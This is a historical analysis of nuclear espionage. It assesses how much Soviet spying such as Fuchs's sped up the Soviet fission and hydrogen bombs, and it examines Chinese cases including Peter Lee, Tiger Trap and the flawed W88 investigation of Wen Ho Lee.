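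These dates suggest that the copied design was ready at about the same time as the plutonium, or earlier, so the time it saved depends on when Soviet designers would have finished their own. They might have finished very late. In 1945 they had no plutonium to test, so they could not have discovered for themselves that it was unsuitable for a gun-type bomb, and Holloway says that Fuchs's information on the problem was entirely new to them. Without it, they might have spent years designing a plutonium gun and learned only in 1948 or 1949 that it would not work. Los Alamos found this out in 1944 and needed about a year to turn to implosion and test a bomb, even with a larger and better-equipped staff.

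The date when enriched uranium became available sets a rough limit on how long the Soviet bomb could have been delayed without spying. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union would have tested a uranium gun-type bomb first if it had had the material, but it did not have useful amounts until about 1951. So even if Soviet designers had failed at implosion, they could probably have tested a uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952, which agrees with Holloway's estimate.

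The model is too simple in one respect, since the spies supplied more than a design. Their reports on graphite reactors and methods of separating uranium probably also helped the Soviet Union produce fissile material sooner. How much sooner depends on what it could have learned from other sources. The Smyth Report identified the production methods that had worked for the Americans in August 1945, when the Soviet project was only beginning to grow. Without spies, the Soviet Union would therefore still have known which plants to build, though it would have lacked the drawings and measurements.

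One to two years is thus a reasonable estimate of the time spying saved on the fission bomb. The biggest saving probably came from learning early that plutonium required implosion and from having a workable implosion design. Spying could do much less about the shortage of uranium, which delayed the reactors.

### What Western forecasters expected

The 1949 test surprised almost everyone in the West, and the forecasts Gordin collected give some support to the idea that spying accounts for the surprise. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that other countries would need five years, which meant a Soviet bomb in about 1951. Leo Szilard had told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six. None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, so the two years between Bethe and Seitz's date and the actual test could be taken as the time spying saved.

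Forecasts of when the Soviets would get the bomb are too unreliable to show how much time spying saved them. In the autumn of 1945 Groves gave three different ranges in three months, ending with 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. Gordin notes that people kept saying "five years" as time passed, and that few said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile.

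The forecasters with the most secret information tended to be the least accurate. Groves knew how little uranium the Soviet Union had and how hard it was to build the plants. These problems slowed the Soviet project more than any others, but he did not foresee how much labor and industry Stalin would force into solving them. The physicists came closer because they put more weight on the science, which was the easier part, so their better forecasts do not show that they understood the project better. Groves's error came at least as much from underestimating Stalin as from overlooking the spies. Although the bomb came sooner than Groves expected, Kurchatov considered it two years late.

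### Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a different case, because the design Fuchs gave away did not work. He left Los Alamos in 1946, when Edward Teller, the physicist who led American work on the weapon, favored a design later called the "classical Super," in which a fission bomb would ignite a large quantity of heavy hydrogen. American scientists found in 1950 that it would fail. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the successful two-stage design in 1951, a year after Fuchs went to prison.

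*Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* gives the fullest account of what the Soviets received. Its author, Goncharov, was a Russian weapons physicist who used archives closed to foreign scholars. Moscow first learned of the American work on the hydrogen bomb in 1945. In September 1947 Fuchs told Aleksandr Feklisov, a KGB officer in London, what he knew about it, but Feklisov was not a physicist and could reproduce the details only roughly. On March 13, 1948, Fuchs handed over documents with a much fuller description of the classical Super. Stalin, Molotov and Beria had a Russian translation by April 20, and on June 10 the government ordered the weapons laboratory to investigate a hydrogen bomb.

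The documents included an important idea called radiation implosion, which uses the radiation from a fission explosion to compress a second part of the weapon. Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had put it into a patent application at Los Alamos in May 1946. Fuchs later falsely told the FBI that he had not given the idea to the Soviets. According to a letter in Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence officer, showed sketches from the patent at a Russian conference in 1996 and said that he had personally collected the documents from Fuchs. Goncharov says that Feklisov met Fuchs, but both accounts give the same date.

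Once the documents were in Moscow, secrecy limited their use. Zeldovich, whose group was studying the classical Super, could read them, but Igor Tamm, whose group at the Physics Institute in Moscow was supposed to check Zeldovich's calculations, could not. In March 1949 Khariton asked officials to give Tamm the stolen measurements of a fusion reaction. They refused to show the documents to "extra" people but agreed to send the figures without naming the source. Tamm got them on April 27, twelve days after an American journal published similar data.

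Tamm's group nevertheless produced the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. In the autumn of 1948 one of its members, Andrei Sakharov, thought of arranging fusion fuel and uranium in layers. Teller had a similar idea earlier, but Goncharov concludes that Sakharov reached his independently, and Holloway knows of no evidence that intelligence helped him. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of this type in August 1953. Zeldovich's approach, based on the intelligence, did not produce a workable design, and Soviet scientists gave it up early in 1954.

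American scientists had been arguing about Fuchs's contribution since 1952. Bethe wrote to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that if the Russians had relied on Fuchs, "it must have led to the same failure." He also thought the Teller-Ulam design arose partly by accident and was not a natural development of the earlier work. Teller countered that improving the old ideas could well have led to the new one, and he worried that Fuchs had passed on radiation implosion.

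Holloway thinks Goncharov's evidence supports Bethe on the main point, because Fuchs's information did not lead to a workable design. Teller was right about what Fuchs had disclosed, but in the late 1940s nobody on either side understood how important radiation implosion would become. The material still had some value. *John von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs* (Bernstein, 2010) reports that the United States tested a heavily modified version of the patented device in May 1951 and that it ignited fusion fuel. Soviet scientists also had the idea on file when they began looking for a two-stage design.

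How Soviet scientists arrived at a two-stage design is still uncertain. An article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) raises the possibility that they had a source other than Fuchs. Goncharov found that they learned nothing useful from the first American two-stage test, in November 1952. Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* argues that Sakharov's layered bomb was crucial to the later design. The best evidence against a theft is a letter that Kurchatov, Khariton and others sent to the Soviet leadership in November 1955, just before their own two-stage test. They judged from the size of the American explosions that the Americans had probably thought of the same principle, but wrote that they did not know, whereas scientists working from a stolen design would have known.

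Fuchs therefore made the Soviet Union start serious work on a hydrogen bomb earlier, without showing it how to build one. The earlier start may not have saved much time. Soviet physicists recommended a full program in the summer of 1949, but Beria, busy with the fission bomb, did not act until President Truman announced the American program at the end of January 1950. Stalin signed the necessary decrees within a month. The failed design may also have delayed the Soviets, since it occupied some of their best theorists for more than five years.

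### Did an earlier bomb lead to the Korean War?

If spying advanced the Soviet bomb by a year or more, it may have contributed to the Korean War. In 1948 Stalin rejected a North Korean proposal to invade the South because he feared that the United States would intervene. He agreed in early 1950, and John Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev argue in their 2009 book *Spies* that he did so partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

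The dates are consistent with the bomb having influenced Stalin's decision. He consented to the invasion within months of the Soviet test, and North Korea invaded on June 25, 1950. If spying saved less than about five months, he would have had the bomb before he decided anyway. If it saved one to two years, he would have had to decide without the bomb, although he might have acted expecting to have it soon.

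It is much harder to show that the bomb changed Stalin's mind. Since 1948, American troops had also left South Korea, and the communists had won the civil war in China. Stalin also did not act as if he thought he had a deterrent. He kept the test secret, and when Truman revealed it, the Soviet government responded with misleading statements. The Carnegie Corporation article on Holloway's book cites this secrecy as a sign that the test had not made Stalin feel secure. The Soviet Union had very few bombs in 1950, and boasting about them might have invited an attack.

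Spying could also have made Stalin bolder without speeding up the bomb. He knew from Fuchs how few atomic bombs the United States had just after the war (nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947). Holloway thinks that in the late 1940s Stalin did not expect a major war for twenty or thirty years and thought it essential to show that American bombs did not frighten him. He had already acted on that view over Berlin in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test. The test may have made it easier for him to approve the invasion of South Korea, but the evidence does not show that he would have refused without it.

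## What did laboratory scientists tell China before the W88 case?

By the late 1970s, American officials believed China was also obtaining secrets from the weapons laboratories. Two cases preceded the inquiry into the W88, the warhead at the center of the 1999 scandal. The FBI suspected Gwo-Bao Min, an engineer at Livermore, of giving China information on the neutron bomb, but never charged him. Peter Lee, a physicist, confessed to answering Chinese weapons scientists' questions in Beijing hotels.

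### Tiger Trap

The secrets in the Livermore case concerned the W70, a warhead that could serve as a neutron bomb, which is designed to kill mainly by radiation. The United States learned in the late 1970s that China had stolen W70 design information from a weapons laboratory, according to the House Select Committee's *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), part of the Cox Report. China tested a neutron bomb in 1988, but the test does not show how much the American information helped.

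The FBI investigated Min, who was born in Taiwan, under the code name Tiger Trap. *China*, a Congressional Research Service report to Congress, says that he was fired after a two-year inquiry and that prosecutors did not charge him because they had too little evidence. A March 1999 press article, *Suspect in Probe of China Atomic Spying Fails Polygraph*, says he resigned after the authorities confronted him. Both could be true if the laboratory let him choose between resigning and being fired. The press did not name him until late 2000, when the case was reportedly still open.

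The dates conflict too. The Congressional Research Service says the FBI began its inquiry "perhaps in 1986," but agents were already listening to Min's telephone calls in 1982, after he had left Livermore. If they investigated him for two years before he left, they must have started by 1980. The press article dates the alleged disclosure to 1981, which is too late for a theft the United States discovered in the 1970s. Either 1981 is a mistake or Min came under suspicion for more than one disclosure.

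American officials were confident that W70 information had reached China but could not prove that Min had sent it, so Tiger Trap is a case of suspected espionage. The Congressional Research Service does not say what he worked on, whether he could see W70 data or whether he had traveled to China, so readers cannot judge the suspicion against him from its account.

In early 1996 American intelligence learned from one of its spies that China had sought more neutron-bomb data in 1995, and some people guessed that the 1988 test had failed. The House Select Committee counted this as a second theft from a weapons laboratory, but the Congressional Research Service reported that the government had no evidence that any of the laboratories was involved. Caution seems right because the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both admitted that their report described a worst case.

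### Wen Ho Lee's telephone call

In December 1982 Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, telephoned Min. FBI agents overheard the call (Los Angeles Times, 2000), which first brought Lee to the attention of counterintelligence. He initially denied making the call. He also said he had not known the FBI was investigating Min.

The call was weak evidence against Lee. Calling a man under investigation is not a crime, and an innocent person might have called Min too. His lie about it gave the FBI a better reason to investigate him. But later in the 1980s Lee and his wife, Sylvia, acted as FBI informants, reporting on Chinese scientists they had met on two trips to China. The FBI would hardly have used him this way if it had thought the call proved he was a spy.

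The call mattered again in the 1990s. In July 1996, a DOE analysis raised the possibility that Lee had been involved in the neutron-bomb leak. By then, investigators were looking for whoever had given China information on the W88.

### Peter Lee in Beijing

Peter Lee, a naturalized American born in Taiwan, worked at Livermore from 1976 to 1984 and then at Los Alamos until 1991. He worked on laser fusion and specialized in diagnostics, which meant measuring laser experiments and nuclear tests that are over almost instantly. In one common form of laser fusion, lasers heat a small metal container called a hohlraum, and the X-rays from its walls compress a capsule of fusion fuel. Scientists hope to generate electricity this way, but the experiments also reproduce some of the physics of a thermonuclear warhead. DOE kept most details of the experiments secret until 1993.

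Peter Lee visited China from December 22, 1984, to January 19, 1985. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Investigation of Peter Lee* (2001) gives the fullest account of the trip. On January 9, Chen Nengkuan, a scientist at the academy that runs China's nuclear weapons program, met Lee in a Beijing hotel room. Chen told Lee that China was poor and needed his help. He said that his questions were classified, but that Lee could answer by nodding or shaking his head. Chen then drew a hohlraum and asked about it, and Lee answered.

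The next day Lee met a group from the academy at another hotel. One of them was Yu Min, whom Americans have compared to Edward Teller. Lee answered questions for about two hours. He drew several hohlraums, gave figures from experiments, described problems in American simulations of weapons tests, and discussed part of a classified paper he had written at Livermore in 1982.

This account comes largely from Lee's own confession. *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee And Dr. Peter Lee* (2001) is also less official than its title suggests. Senator Arlen Specter, who led the inquiry, acknowledged in it that he published it after his subcommittee failed to reach bipartisan agreement. The report sharply criticizes the Justice Department, but its description of the hotel meetings matches the FBI's testimony.

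Lee told the FBI that he had helped because China was "such a poor country" and a scientist had asked him to, and that he wanted to bring Chinese science closer to the American level. His lawyer added that Lee had hoped to improve his reputation in China. Lee had just failed a lie-detector test and had reason to present his motives favorably, but the report mentions no payment except the expenses of a later trip, and sympathy and vanity would be enough to explain what he did.

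### The FBI's inquiry

The FBI opened a case on Lee in April 1991 and called it Royal Tourist. Daniel Sayner, an FBI official in Los Angeles, said the Bureau had acted on "sensitive information." He gave the 1991 date in Senate Judiciary Committee hearings published as *The Peter Lee Case* (2001), but the Congressional Research Service puts the start in 1990. The Bureau began a full investigation in 1993 and electronic surveillance in February 1994. By then Lee had returned to TRW, a defense contractor, where he worked on using radar to detect submarines from their effects on the sea surface.

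It is uncertain what the FBI knew about the Beijing meetings. Michael Liebman, a Justice Department lawyer on the case, testified that American intelligence had not known of the 1985 disclosures until Lee confessed. Specter's report refers to an earlier allegation that Lee had helped China's weapons program in the early 1980s. The prosecutor also said that he had never had better corroboration for a confession. Some of it was so sensitive that he had orders to drop the case if a trial might expose it. As with Venona, the government might know that something had happened but be unable to prove it in court.

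The FBI made progress when Lee lied about a trip to China. He told TRW that he was going on vacation at his own expense. In May 1997 he lectured on his radar work to nearly 30 scientists at a weapons institute in Beijing, and a few days later he gave the same lecture in another city. When he returned, he denied on a company form that any foreigners had asked him for technical information.

Lee repeated the story to an FBI agent in June. In August he admitted lying about the purpose of the trip but still claimed to have paid for it, so the agents asked for receipts. He then e-mailed a contact in China asking for receipts that showed he had paid in cash, with his and his wife's names in English. The FBI was reading his e-mail, so when he produced the receipts on September 3, the agents could tell they were false.

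The surveillance order expired the same day, and nobody renewed it. The FBI said this was because Justice Department officials considered its information stale, but the officials disputed that. A listening device in Lee's home had been discovered in July, so that part of the surveillance was already much less useful.

On October 7 Lee took a lie-detector test, and the examiner judged three of his answers deceptive, including his denial that he had given classified information to unauthorized people. He then confessed on videotape to the 1985 disclosures and also admitted giving away classified information in the 1997 lectures. In December he pleaded guilty to charges less serious than espionage and did not go to prison. More than three years of surveillance had not led to an arrest, but his lies about an airline ticket and some hotel bills gave the agents something definite to confront him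 with.

### Did Lee tell the whole story?

Government experts thought Lee had confessed to only part of what he had done. He failed another lie-detector test in February 1998. The next month Thomas Cook, a Los Alamos scientist, helped question Lee, who denied knowing about classified publications he had written or edited. Lee was willing to describe other things he had taught the Chinese, but Cook called them "freshman physics" and thought it unlikely that leading weapons scientists had needed such lessons from him.

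Lee had also exchanged more than 300 letters with Chinese contacts between 1981 and 1987, and more than 300 e-mail messages between 1994 and 1997. DOE officials wrote that many of these described activities at Livermore far outside his own job, but that they could not identify classified information in any of them. Lee probably told the Chinese more than he admitted, but nobody has proved any specific further disclosure from the laboratories.

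The experts also disagreed about the value of the 1985 disclosures. DOE told the court that Lee had given China's weapons program "significant material assistance." Cook explained that a country moving from crude warheads to advanced ones needs to measure how its test devices perform, and that Lee knew how to interpret such measurements. Defense witnesses, who had not seen Lee's confession, answered that his work concerned energy. Cook pointed out that the United States used laser fusion to help maintain its own warheads.

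Cook was right that the work had military uses, but how much Lee's disclosure helped China is less clear, because Cook's argument depended on an estimate of how advanced Chinese scientists were in 1985. By the time Lee confessed, DOE had declassified much of the subject, partly because so many foreign scientists had published on it. The disclosure could still have done harm, since it would have given the Chinese the information about eight years early.

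### How elicitation works

Chen's approach to Lee was a form of elicitation, the drawing out of secrets in ordinary professional conversation. Elicitation often starts with an invitation to give a lecture. The hosts praise the visitor's work and mention a problem both sides are struggling with. Then someone asks a small question, perhaps one the visitor has partly answered in print. Each answer makes it more awkward to refuse the next question, which goes a little further. Scientists are used to answering questions after a talk, and a visitor who suddenly stops may feel rude or fear looking ignorant.

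Several of these steps appear in Lee's confession. Chen asked for sympathy before he asked for information, and nodding must have felt less like a betrayal than answering aloud would have. By the next day Lee was drawing diagrams for some of China's best weapons scientists, whose attention was probably flattering. But Chen was unusually blunt in saying that his questions were classified. If he had not said so, Lee could have claimed he thought they were discussing open science.

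Elicitation leaves little evidence because the scientist only has to talk. Police could have seized the papers Harry Gold carried away from Santa Fe, but the only witnesses in Beijing were Lee and the people he was helping. DOE required Lee to report every contact with Chinese citizens, which could have supplied some evidence, but he did not. The American Institute of Physics' *Confronted by Clinton and Congress Over Security, Richardson Drops Objections* (1999) reported that security officers often failed to question scientists after their trips. Edward Curran, DOE's head of counterintelligence, said some scientists had visited Soviet or Russian nuclear laboratories many times without being debriefed. Lee would probably have lied in a debriefing in 1985, but investigators would then have had a false statement to check.

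Intent is even harder to prove, as the dispute over the 1997 lectures shows. Lee's talk drew on his 1995 paper, whose paragraphs were marked unclassified except for one explaining that the document as a whole was sensitive. Livermore had a public web page on the same radar research, and Richard Twogood, who had led the program, had described it in open testimony to Congress. But Twogood thought Lee had revealed the program's most important technical achievement and that the information was probably secret. A Navy official wrote that similar material had appeared in unclassified briefings. In 2000, after reviewing transcripts of the confession, the same official and two colleagues concluded that the information was confidential, the lowest level of classification.

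If experts with the papers in front of them could not agree, a scientist answering questions at a blackboard could easily say too much by accident. He could also do so on purpose and later claim it was an accident. Lee lost that defense because he repeatedly admitted knowing the information was classified. Most people who say too much at a conference will not give prosecutors such an admission.

### Did China spy differently from the Soviet Union?

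Writers on intelligence often contrast the Soviet Union, which recruited agents and ran them through officers and couriers, with China, which supposedly gathers small pieces of information from many travelers and students. *The China Problem*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says American intelligence calls China's method the "mosaic" approach. The article treats Peter Lee as an example of classic spying within that approach.

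Lee's case does not fit the mosaic theory well. His two-hour briefing on classified work was more than a scrap of information, and his hosts kept in touch with him for years. The Soviet cases do not fit the contrast neatly either, since Fuchs and Hall volunteered and Greenglass got some of his information by listening to friends talk.

Fuchs had to explain the hydrogen bomb to Feklisov, who was not a physicist, whereas Lee talked directly to the scientists who wanted the information. They could ask him to explain a point again, and they may have picked up some tacit knowledge as well.

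China may also have used a more traditional agent. Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, was a paid FBI informant on China whom the authorities later suspected of also working for Chinese intelligence. She allegedly told China about Tiger Trap in 1990. She had affairs with the FBI agents William Cleveland, who had led Tiger Trap, and James J. Smith, who supervised the agents on the Peter Lee case. Investigators reportedly found a telephone list connected with Royal Tourist in her house. But prosecutors never charged Leung with espionage, and a judge dismissed the charges they brought over classified documents. She later admitted to a tax offense and to making false statements to the FBI. An FBI agent said in 2003 that there was no evidence of compromises beyond those in the charges.

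These few cases do not show whether China also collected scraps of information on a large scale. A traveler who lets slip one useful remark is unlikely to be prosecuted, so the shortage of prosecutions is weak evidence against the theory, and it does not prove that the method is working. The American Institute of Physics thought the Cox Report was "on shaky ground" in describing a vast Chinese spy network of front companies, students and visiting scientists.

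### The Chinese state and Chinese Americans

The evidence against the Chinese state in Peter Lee's case is good, and none of it depends on his ancestry. China's weapons academy sent senior scientists to question him and later hosted his lecture in Beijing. The Chinese side also paid for his 1997 trip, and a contact in China supplied false receipts.

Min, Peter Lee and Wen Ho Lee were all born in Taiwan. Counterintelligence officials argued that they could not ignore ancestry because Chinese intelligence was known to target ethnic Chinese. But Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled out Wen Ho Lee because of racial bias, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Spy Case Produces Heavy Fallout, Little Else*.

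The officials may have been right about whom China approached. That would justify warning Chinese American scientists, but it would be weak evidence of who would agree to help, since most people approached may well refuse or report it. Three suspects are also too few to establish a pattern, particularly if investigators were looking mainly at people of Chinese descent, because such a search will find its suspects in that group and may miss everyone else. If the allegations against Leung were true, China learned about Tiger Trap through an FBI informant whose handlers were not watching her closely enough.

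## What did the W88 investigation establish?

The W88 is a thermonuclear warhead that American submarines carry on the Trident II missile. In the 1990s it was the most advanced of the small American warheads. Because a missile can lift only a limited weight, smaller, lighter warheads let a country put long-range weapons on submarines and trucks, which are hard to find and destroy, or fit several warheads on one missile. China then had only about 20 missiles that could reach all of the United States, and it was developing mobile and submarine-launched missiles.

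American intelligence took notice when China tested smaller thermonuclear warheads between 1992 and 1996. The investigation that followed established that China had obtained some classified information about the W88, but not who had supplied it or even which organization it had come from.

### The walk-in document

In 1995 a walk-in outside China gave the CIA a secret Chinese document, reportedly from 1988, that described American warheads. The House Select Committee said it contained design information on the W88 and technical information on five other warheads. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, counted seven warheads in all. The board wrote in *Assessments*, part of its 1999 report, that serious questions remained about when and why the document was written, but it had no doubt that some of the contents were still highly sensitive.

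According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee thought the document "definitely confirmed" a suspicion of theft that Chinese tests had raised before the walk-in appeared. The document is good evidence that China had American information, but much weaker evidence that Chinese designers had used it in the warheads they tested, because a country can collect facts about a rival's weapons without copying them.

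### What the weapons designers concluded

Notra Trulock, who headed DOE's intelligence office, had a few analysts study the evidence in the spring of 1995. They suspected espionage, and he enlarged the group to include weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It became known as the Kindred Spirit Analytical Group, after the code name of the case.

The fullest account of the panel's work is in the Bellows report, which the Attorney General's Review Team, led by federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, wrote in 1999 and 2000. Its chapter on the panel, *The Predicate*, describes four meetings, the last on September 7, 1995. The members argued over almost every phrase of a two-page list of nine points, and never wrote a full report.

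The panel found that China had obtained a limited amount of classified information, which had helped Chinese designers learn what was achievable and avoid dead ends. Information of this kind is the most basic nuclear secret and contains much less than a blueprint. The panel also left open the possibility that China had made its advances on its own.

Government censors deleted the exact wording of the nine points from the published Bellows report, but an FBI agent described part of their content in a message of October 1995. According to the agent, China could possibly have arrived at the information without help, though it probably had not, and a leak could not be attributed to any one laboratory or organization. The agent had this third-hand, but it fits the review team's own description of the panel's findings.

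### What DOE told the FBI

DOE gave the FBI a different account. Trulock drafted a letter, dated September 25, 1995, that announced an inquiry into "the loss of the W-88 weapons design information." On October 31, officials from his office briefed the FBI on what they presented as the panel's assessment. They did not bring the nine points or any of the weapons designers, who did not know the briefing was taking place.

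The FBI's pool of suspects depended on whether someone had leaked the W88's design or only a few facts about it. Someone who gave away the design had probably worked on it, most likely at Los Alamos, while a few facts could have come from anyone with access to a document that contained them. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the FBI had spent years "investigating the wrong crime."

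The team blamed Trulock's office for misinforming the FBI, and the FBI for not checking. Because censors removed the briefers' names, the published text does not settle whether Trulock personally misstated the findings. It also does not show that anyone set out to deceive. One panel member said some analysts were so convinced of their own view that they remembered the group as agreeing with them.

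Trulock defended his office's position for years. When the CIA produced a more cautious paper in 1997, he wrote to its director, George Tenet, that the paper had "a number of important flaws." The CIA's analysts agreed in an internal reply that counterintelligence at the laboratories was poor. He was right about that, but poor counterintelligence was not evidence that the W88 information had leaked from a laboratory.

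### How the search narrowed to the Lees

DOE began its administrative inquiry in the autumn of 1995. The department had one investigator for the job, and the FBI lent him an agent who worked on it for about five weeks. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry* reports three interviews and about two weeks of reading files at each of two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. To avoid alerting a spy, the investigators did not approach most of the scientists who could have told them how widely the W88 information had circulated.

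At Los Alamos, investigators listed seventy employees who had traveled to China and then picked out those who also seemed to have had access to the W88. At Livermore, they relied on a scientist who had searched one of the laboratory's many vaults. The scientist misunderstood a question from the investigator and gave a date of March 1990, apparently for when Livermore had received the material. The investigator then excluded the whole laboratory.

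The FBI agent knew that the work was incomplete. In March 1996 he wrote a plan for a proper investigation that would have covered DOE headquarters, Sandia, Livermore, the Pantex warhead assembly plant in Texas and the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium parts. DOE's investigator cut much of the plan from his 89-page report, and his office removed the rest from the 41-page version it sent to the FBI. Nobody showed the agent the final version, although his name was on it.

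The final version called Wen Ho Lee and his wife, Sylvia, "the most logical suspects." DOE had dropped a third suspect without explanation, which made the evidence against the couple look stronger. As late as April 5, the DOE investigator had written that it was premature to conclude that the Lees were responsible. The FBI received the report on May 28, 1996, and opened a full investigation of the couple two days later.

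Investigators had good reasons to look into Wen Ho Lee. He had access to W88 information, had met Chinese nuclear scientists on two trips to China, and had telephoned the Tiger Trap suspect in 1982. The FBI had also opened a preliminary inquiry on him in 1994. But none of this clearly distinguished him from other people with W88 access who had gone to China, and it did not rule out people at places the investigators had never visited. Will Lueckenhoff, a new senior official in the FBI's Albuquerque office, called DOE's report "a piece of junk" when he read it in late 1998.

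DOE's first investigative plan, from June 1995, gives some support to Robert Vrooman's charge that Lee was singled out because of racial bias. The plan called for starting with American citizens "of Chinese heritage." The Attorney General's Review Team found that nobody had carried out this step. The investigators had instead collected files based on employees' access, travel and contact with Chinese visitors. At least nine of the twenty Livermore employees they listed were born in the United States.

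That is good evidence that the search was not confined to Chinese Americans. It is less convincing on whether ancestry affected how investigators judged the facts about Lee, since the team relied partly on the investigators' own denials. Lee's earlier contact with a suspected spy explains much of their interest in him, but their plan shows that they thought ancestry was relevant.

### How widely the information had spread

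A warhead in service requires a great deal of documentation. Sandia engineers its non-nuclear parts, contractors build the missile and reentry vehicle, and the Navy stores and handles the warhead. All of them need some information about it, even if they could never design one.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that key technical information on the W88 had been available to many government and military bodies since at least 1983. DOE had looked mainly at the years 1984 to 1988. Investigators later found documents from before 1984 that contained the compromised information, so the inquiry had covered too short a period as well as too few places.

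The FBI had several chances to discover this. In September 1996 an interviewee explained to the FBI that plans of a deployed warhead would be available to the Navy and to contractors. His interviewers wrote this down, but nobody acted on it. The CIA's 1997 assessment contradicted DOE's account and should have prompted a review. Instead, the FBI gave the CIA a summary of its case to include with the assessment. The CIA attached it, so DOE's mistake appeared in a paper that seemed independent of DOE.

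FBI agents began to see the problem only in March 1999, when they first visited Sandia and happened to speak to a member of the original panel.

### The FBI's handling of the case

The FBI also did a poor job of investigating the suspect it had. The review team's summary, *Introduction, Executive Summary, Mission Statement, Methodology, and Acknowledgments*, says the case was for long periods the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence work, which ranked fourth from the bottom among the office's programs. FBI headquarters sent two additional agents to help, but Albuquerque gave them other work. According to *Overview of the FBI's Handling of the Wen Ho Lee Investigation*, no more than one agent actively worked on the case at any time until late 1998, and that agent also had to help with drug surveillance and bank robbery cases.

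In 1997 the FBI sought a surveillance order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the 1978 law that lets a special court approve monitoring of suspected foreign agents. The Justice Department office that prepared such applications rejected the FBI's third draft in August, partly because it considered the evidence too old. When the FBI appealed to Attorney General Janet Reno, she assigned the review to an aide who had almost no experience with such applications. He talked to the office but not to the FBI, upheld the rejection, and did not tell Reno his decision.

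The Attorney General's Review Team thought the Justice Department was wrong not to submit the draft to the court, because it contained enough evidence to justify an order. It also found that the FBI had weakened the draft by leaving out important facts about an incident in 1994. But it added that nobody who knew the truth could have submitted the draft, since it repeated DOE's false account of the loss. The department's lawyers did not know the account was false when they kept the draft out of court.

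The review team concluded that the FBI could have searched Lee's office computer without a surveillance order at any time from 1996 to 1998, and possibly as early as 1994, because he had no reasonable expectation of privacy there. In 1995 he had signed waivers allowing the laboratory to monitor his computer use. But an FBI lawyer advised in 1996 that a search required a court order, and the FBI did not learn of the waivers until years later. So the FBI missed the classified files that Lee had copied. Prosecutors charged him over those files in 1999.

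Leaving Lee in his job was worse. The FBI at first asked DOE to let him keep his access to secrets so that he would not notice the investigation. Investigators often do this to gather evidence, but it makes sense only if they are watching the suspect, and the FBI was not watching Lee. He could use the computers that held the laboratory's weapons codes and a vault containing 50,000 classified documents. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told DOE that the investigation was no longer a reason to keep Lee in place. DOE did not restrict his access until December 1998.

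A more energetic investigation would probably have uncovered the copied files earlier. It might also have cleared Lee of giving China the W88 information, or found evidence that he had. But investigating Lee further would not have identified the source if it was a missile contractor or a naval officer.

### Why did the walk-in bring the document?

In July 1996 the CIA sent a warning about the walk-in document to the agencies that had received it. The House Select Committee later disclosed that Chinese intelligence had directed the walk-in. The FBI suspended its investigation of Lee while DOE reviewed the evidence, and resumed it in August when DOE stood by its conclusion.

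If China sent the document on purpose, it revealed that it had American secrets. The Congressional Research Service lists several possible reasons. China may have wanted the CIA to believe what the walk-in told it later. It may have wanted to show that its nuclear weapons were modern enough to deter the United States from intervening in a crisis in Asia. Or it may have hoped to start a disruptive spy hunt, or to make Americans suspicious of Chinese students so that the students would return to China. The Bellows report adds that China may have been watching for an American reaction that would show whether its information was correct.

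The Chinese government may not have planned the release. Someone may have released the document by mistake, or the walk-in may have been selling it on his own. Representative Christopher Cox, who chaired the House committee, said that the walk-in had also offered material to Taiwan. Some people suspected that a rival of China had planted the papers.

Intelligence services have long used real secrets to establish false agents, which would explain why the document was accurate. But the W88 information seems a lot to give away for an agent's credibility, unless Chinese officials thought it had little further use. A spy hunt followed, but that does not show that anyone in China intended one. The published evidence is too limited to choose among these explanations.

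The walk-in's motive matters less for establishing that classified information leaked than for finding the source. American experts could check the document against the real warheads, and none of the 1995 panel members whom the review team interviewed thought the CIA's warning had changed the conclusion that classified information had leaked. But a service that deliberately released a document could have removed or altered anything that pointed to its agent. The walk-in might also have known something useful, but the FBI did not try to question him for leads before 1999.

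### The search turns to missile contractors

The FBI widened its investigation in April 1999. By October 2000 it was concentrating on the Defense Department and its contractors, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Intelligence agencies had concluded that China had obtained more secrets about missiles, including the heat shield that protects a warhead on its way down, than about the nuclear weapons themselves.

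This fitted the panel's 1995 findings better than DOE's theory had. A contractor working on the missile could have had both a description of the warhead's outside characteristics and data on the heat shield, while a physicist at Los Alamos would have had less reason to know about the shield. But the pattern could also mean that China had several sources, or had assembled the document from papers stolen at different times.

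The government has never publicly identified the source of the W88 information, so the leak remains a case of suspected espionage. The investigation began in earnest more than ten years after some of the relevant documents had been sent out, and by then everyone involved knew from the newspapers that the FBI was looking for the source.

### The Rudman report

President Clinton asked the Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in March 1999 to examine security at the weapons laboratories. Warren Rudman, a former Republican senator, led the review, and his panel interviewed more than 100 witnesses within three months. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) described DOE as embodying "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst."

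Rudman's panel thought DOE was incapable of reforming itself. When Congress created the department in 1977, classified weapons documents were on library shelves open to the public at Los Alamos. Offices with overlapping powers shared responsibility for security, so nobody had to answer for a failure. Many scientists thought protecting secrets was hopeless or unnecessary. Outside reviewers had reported such problems for two decades, but none of the reforms had lasted.

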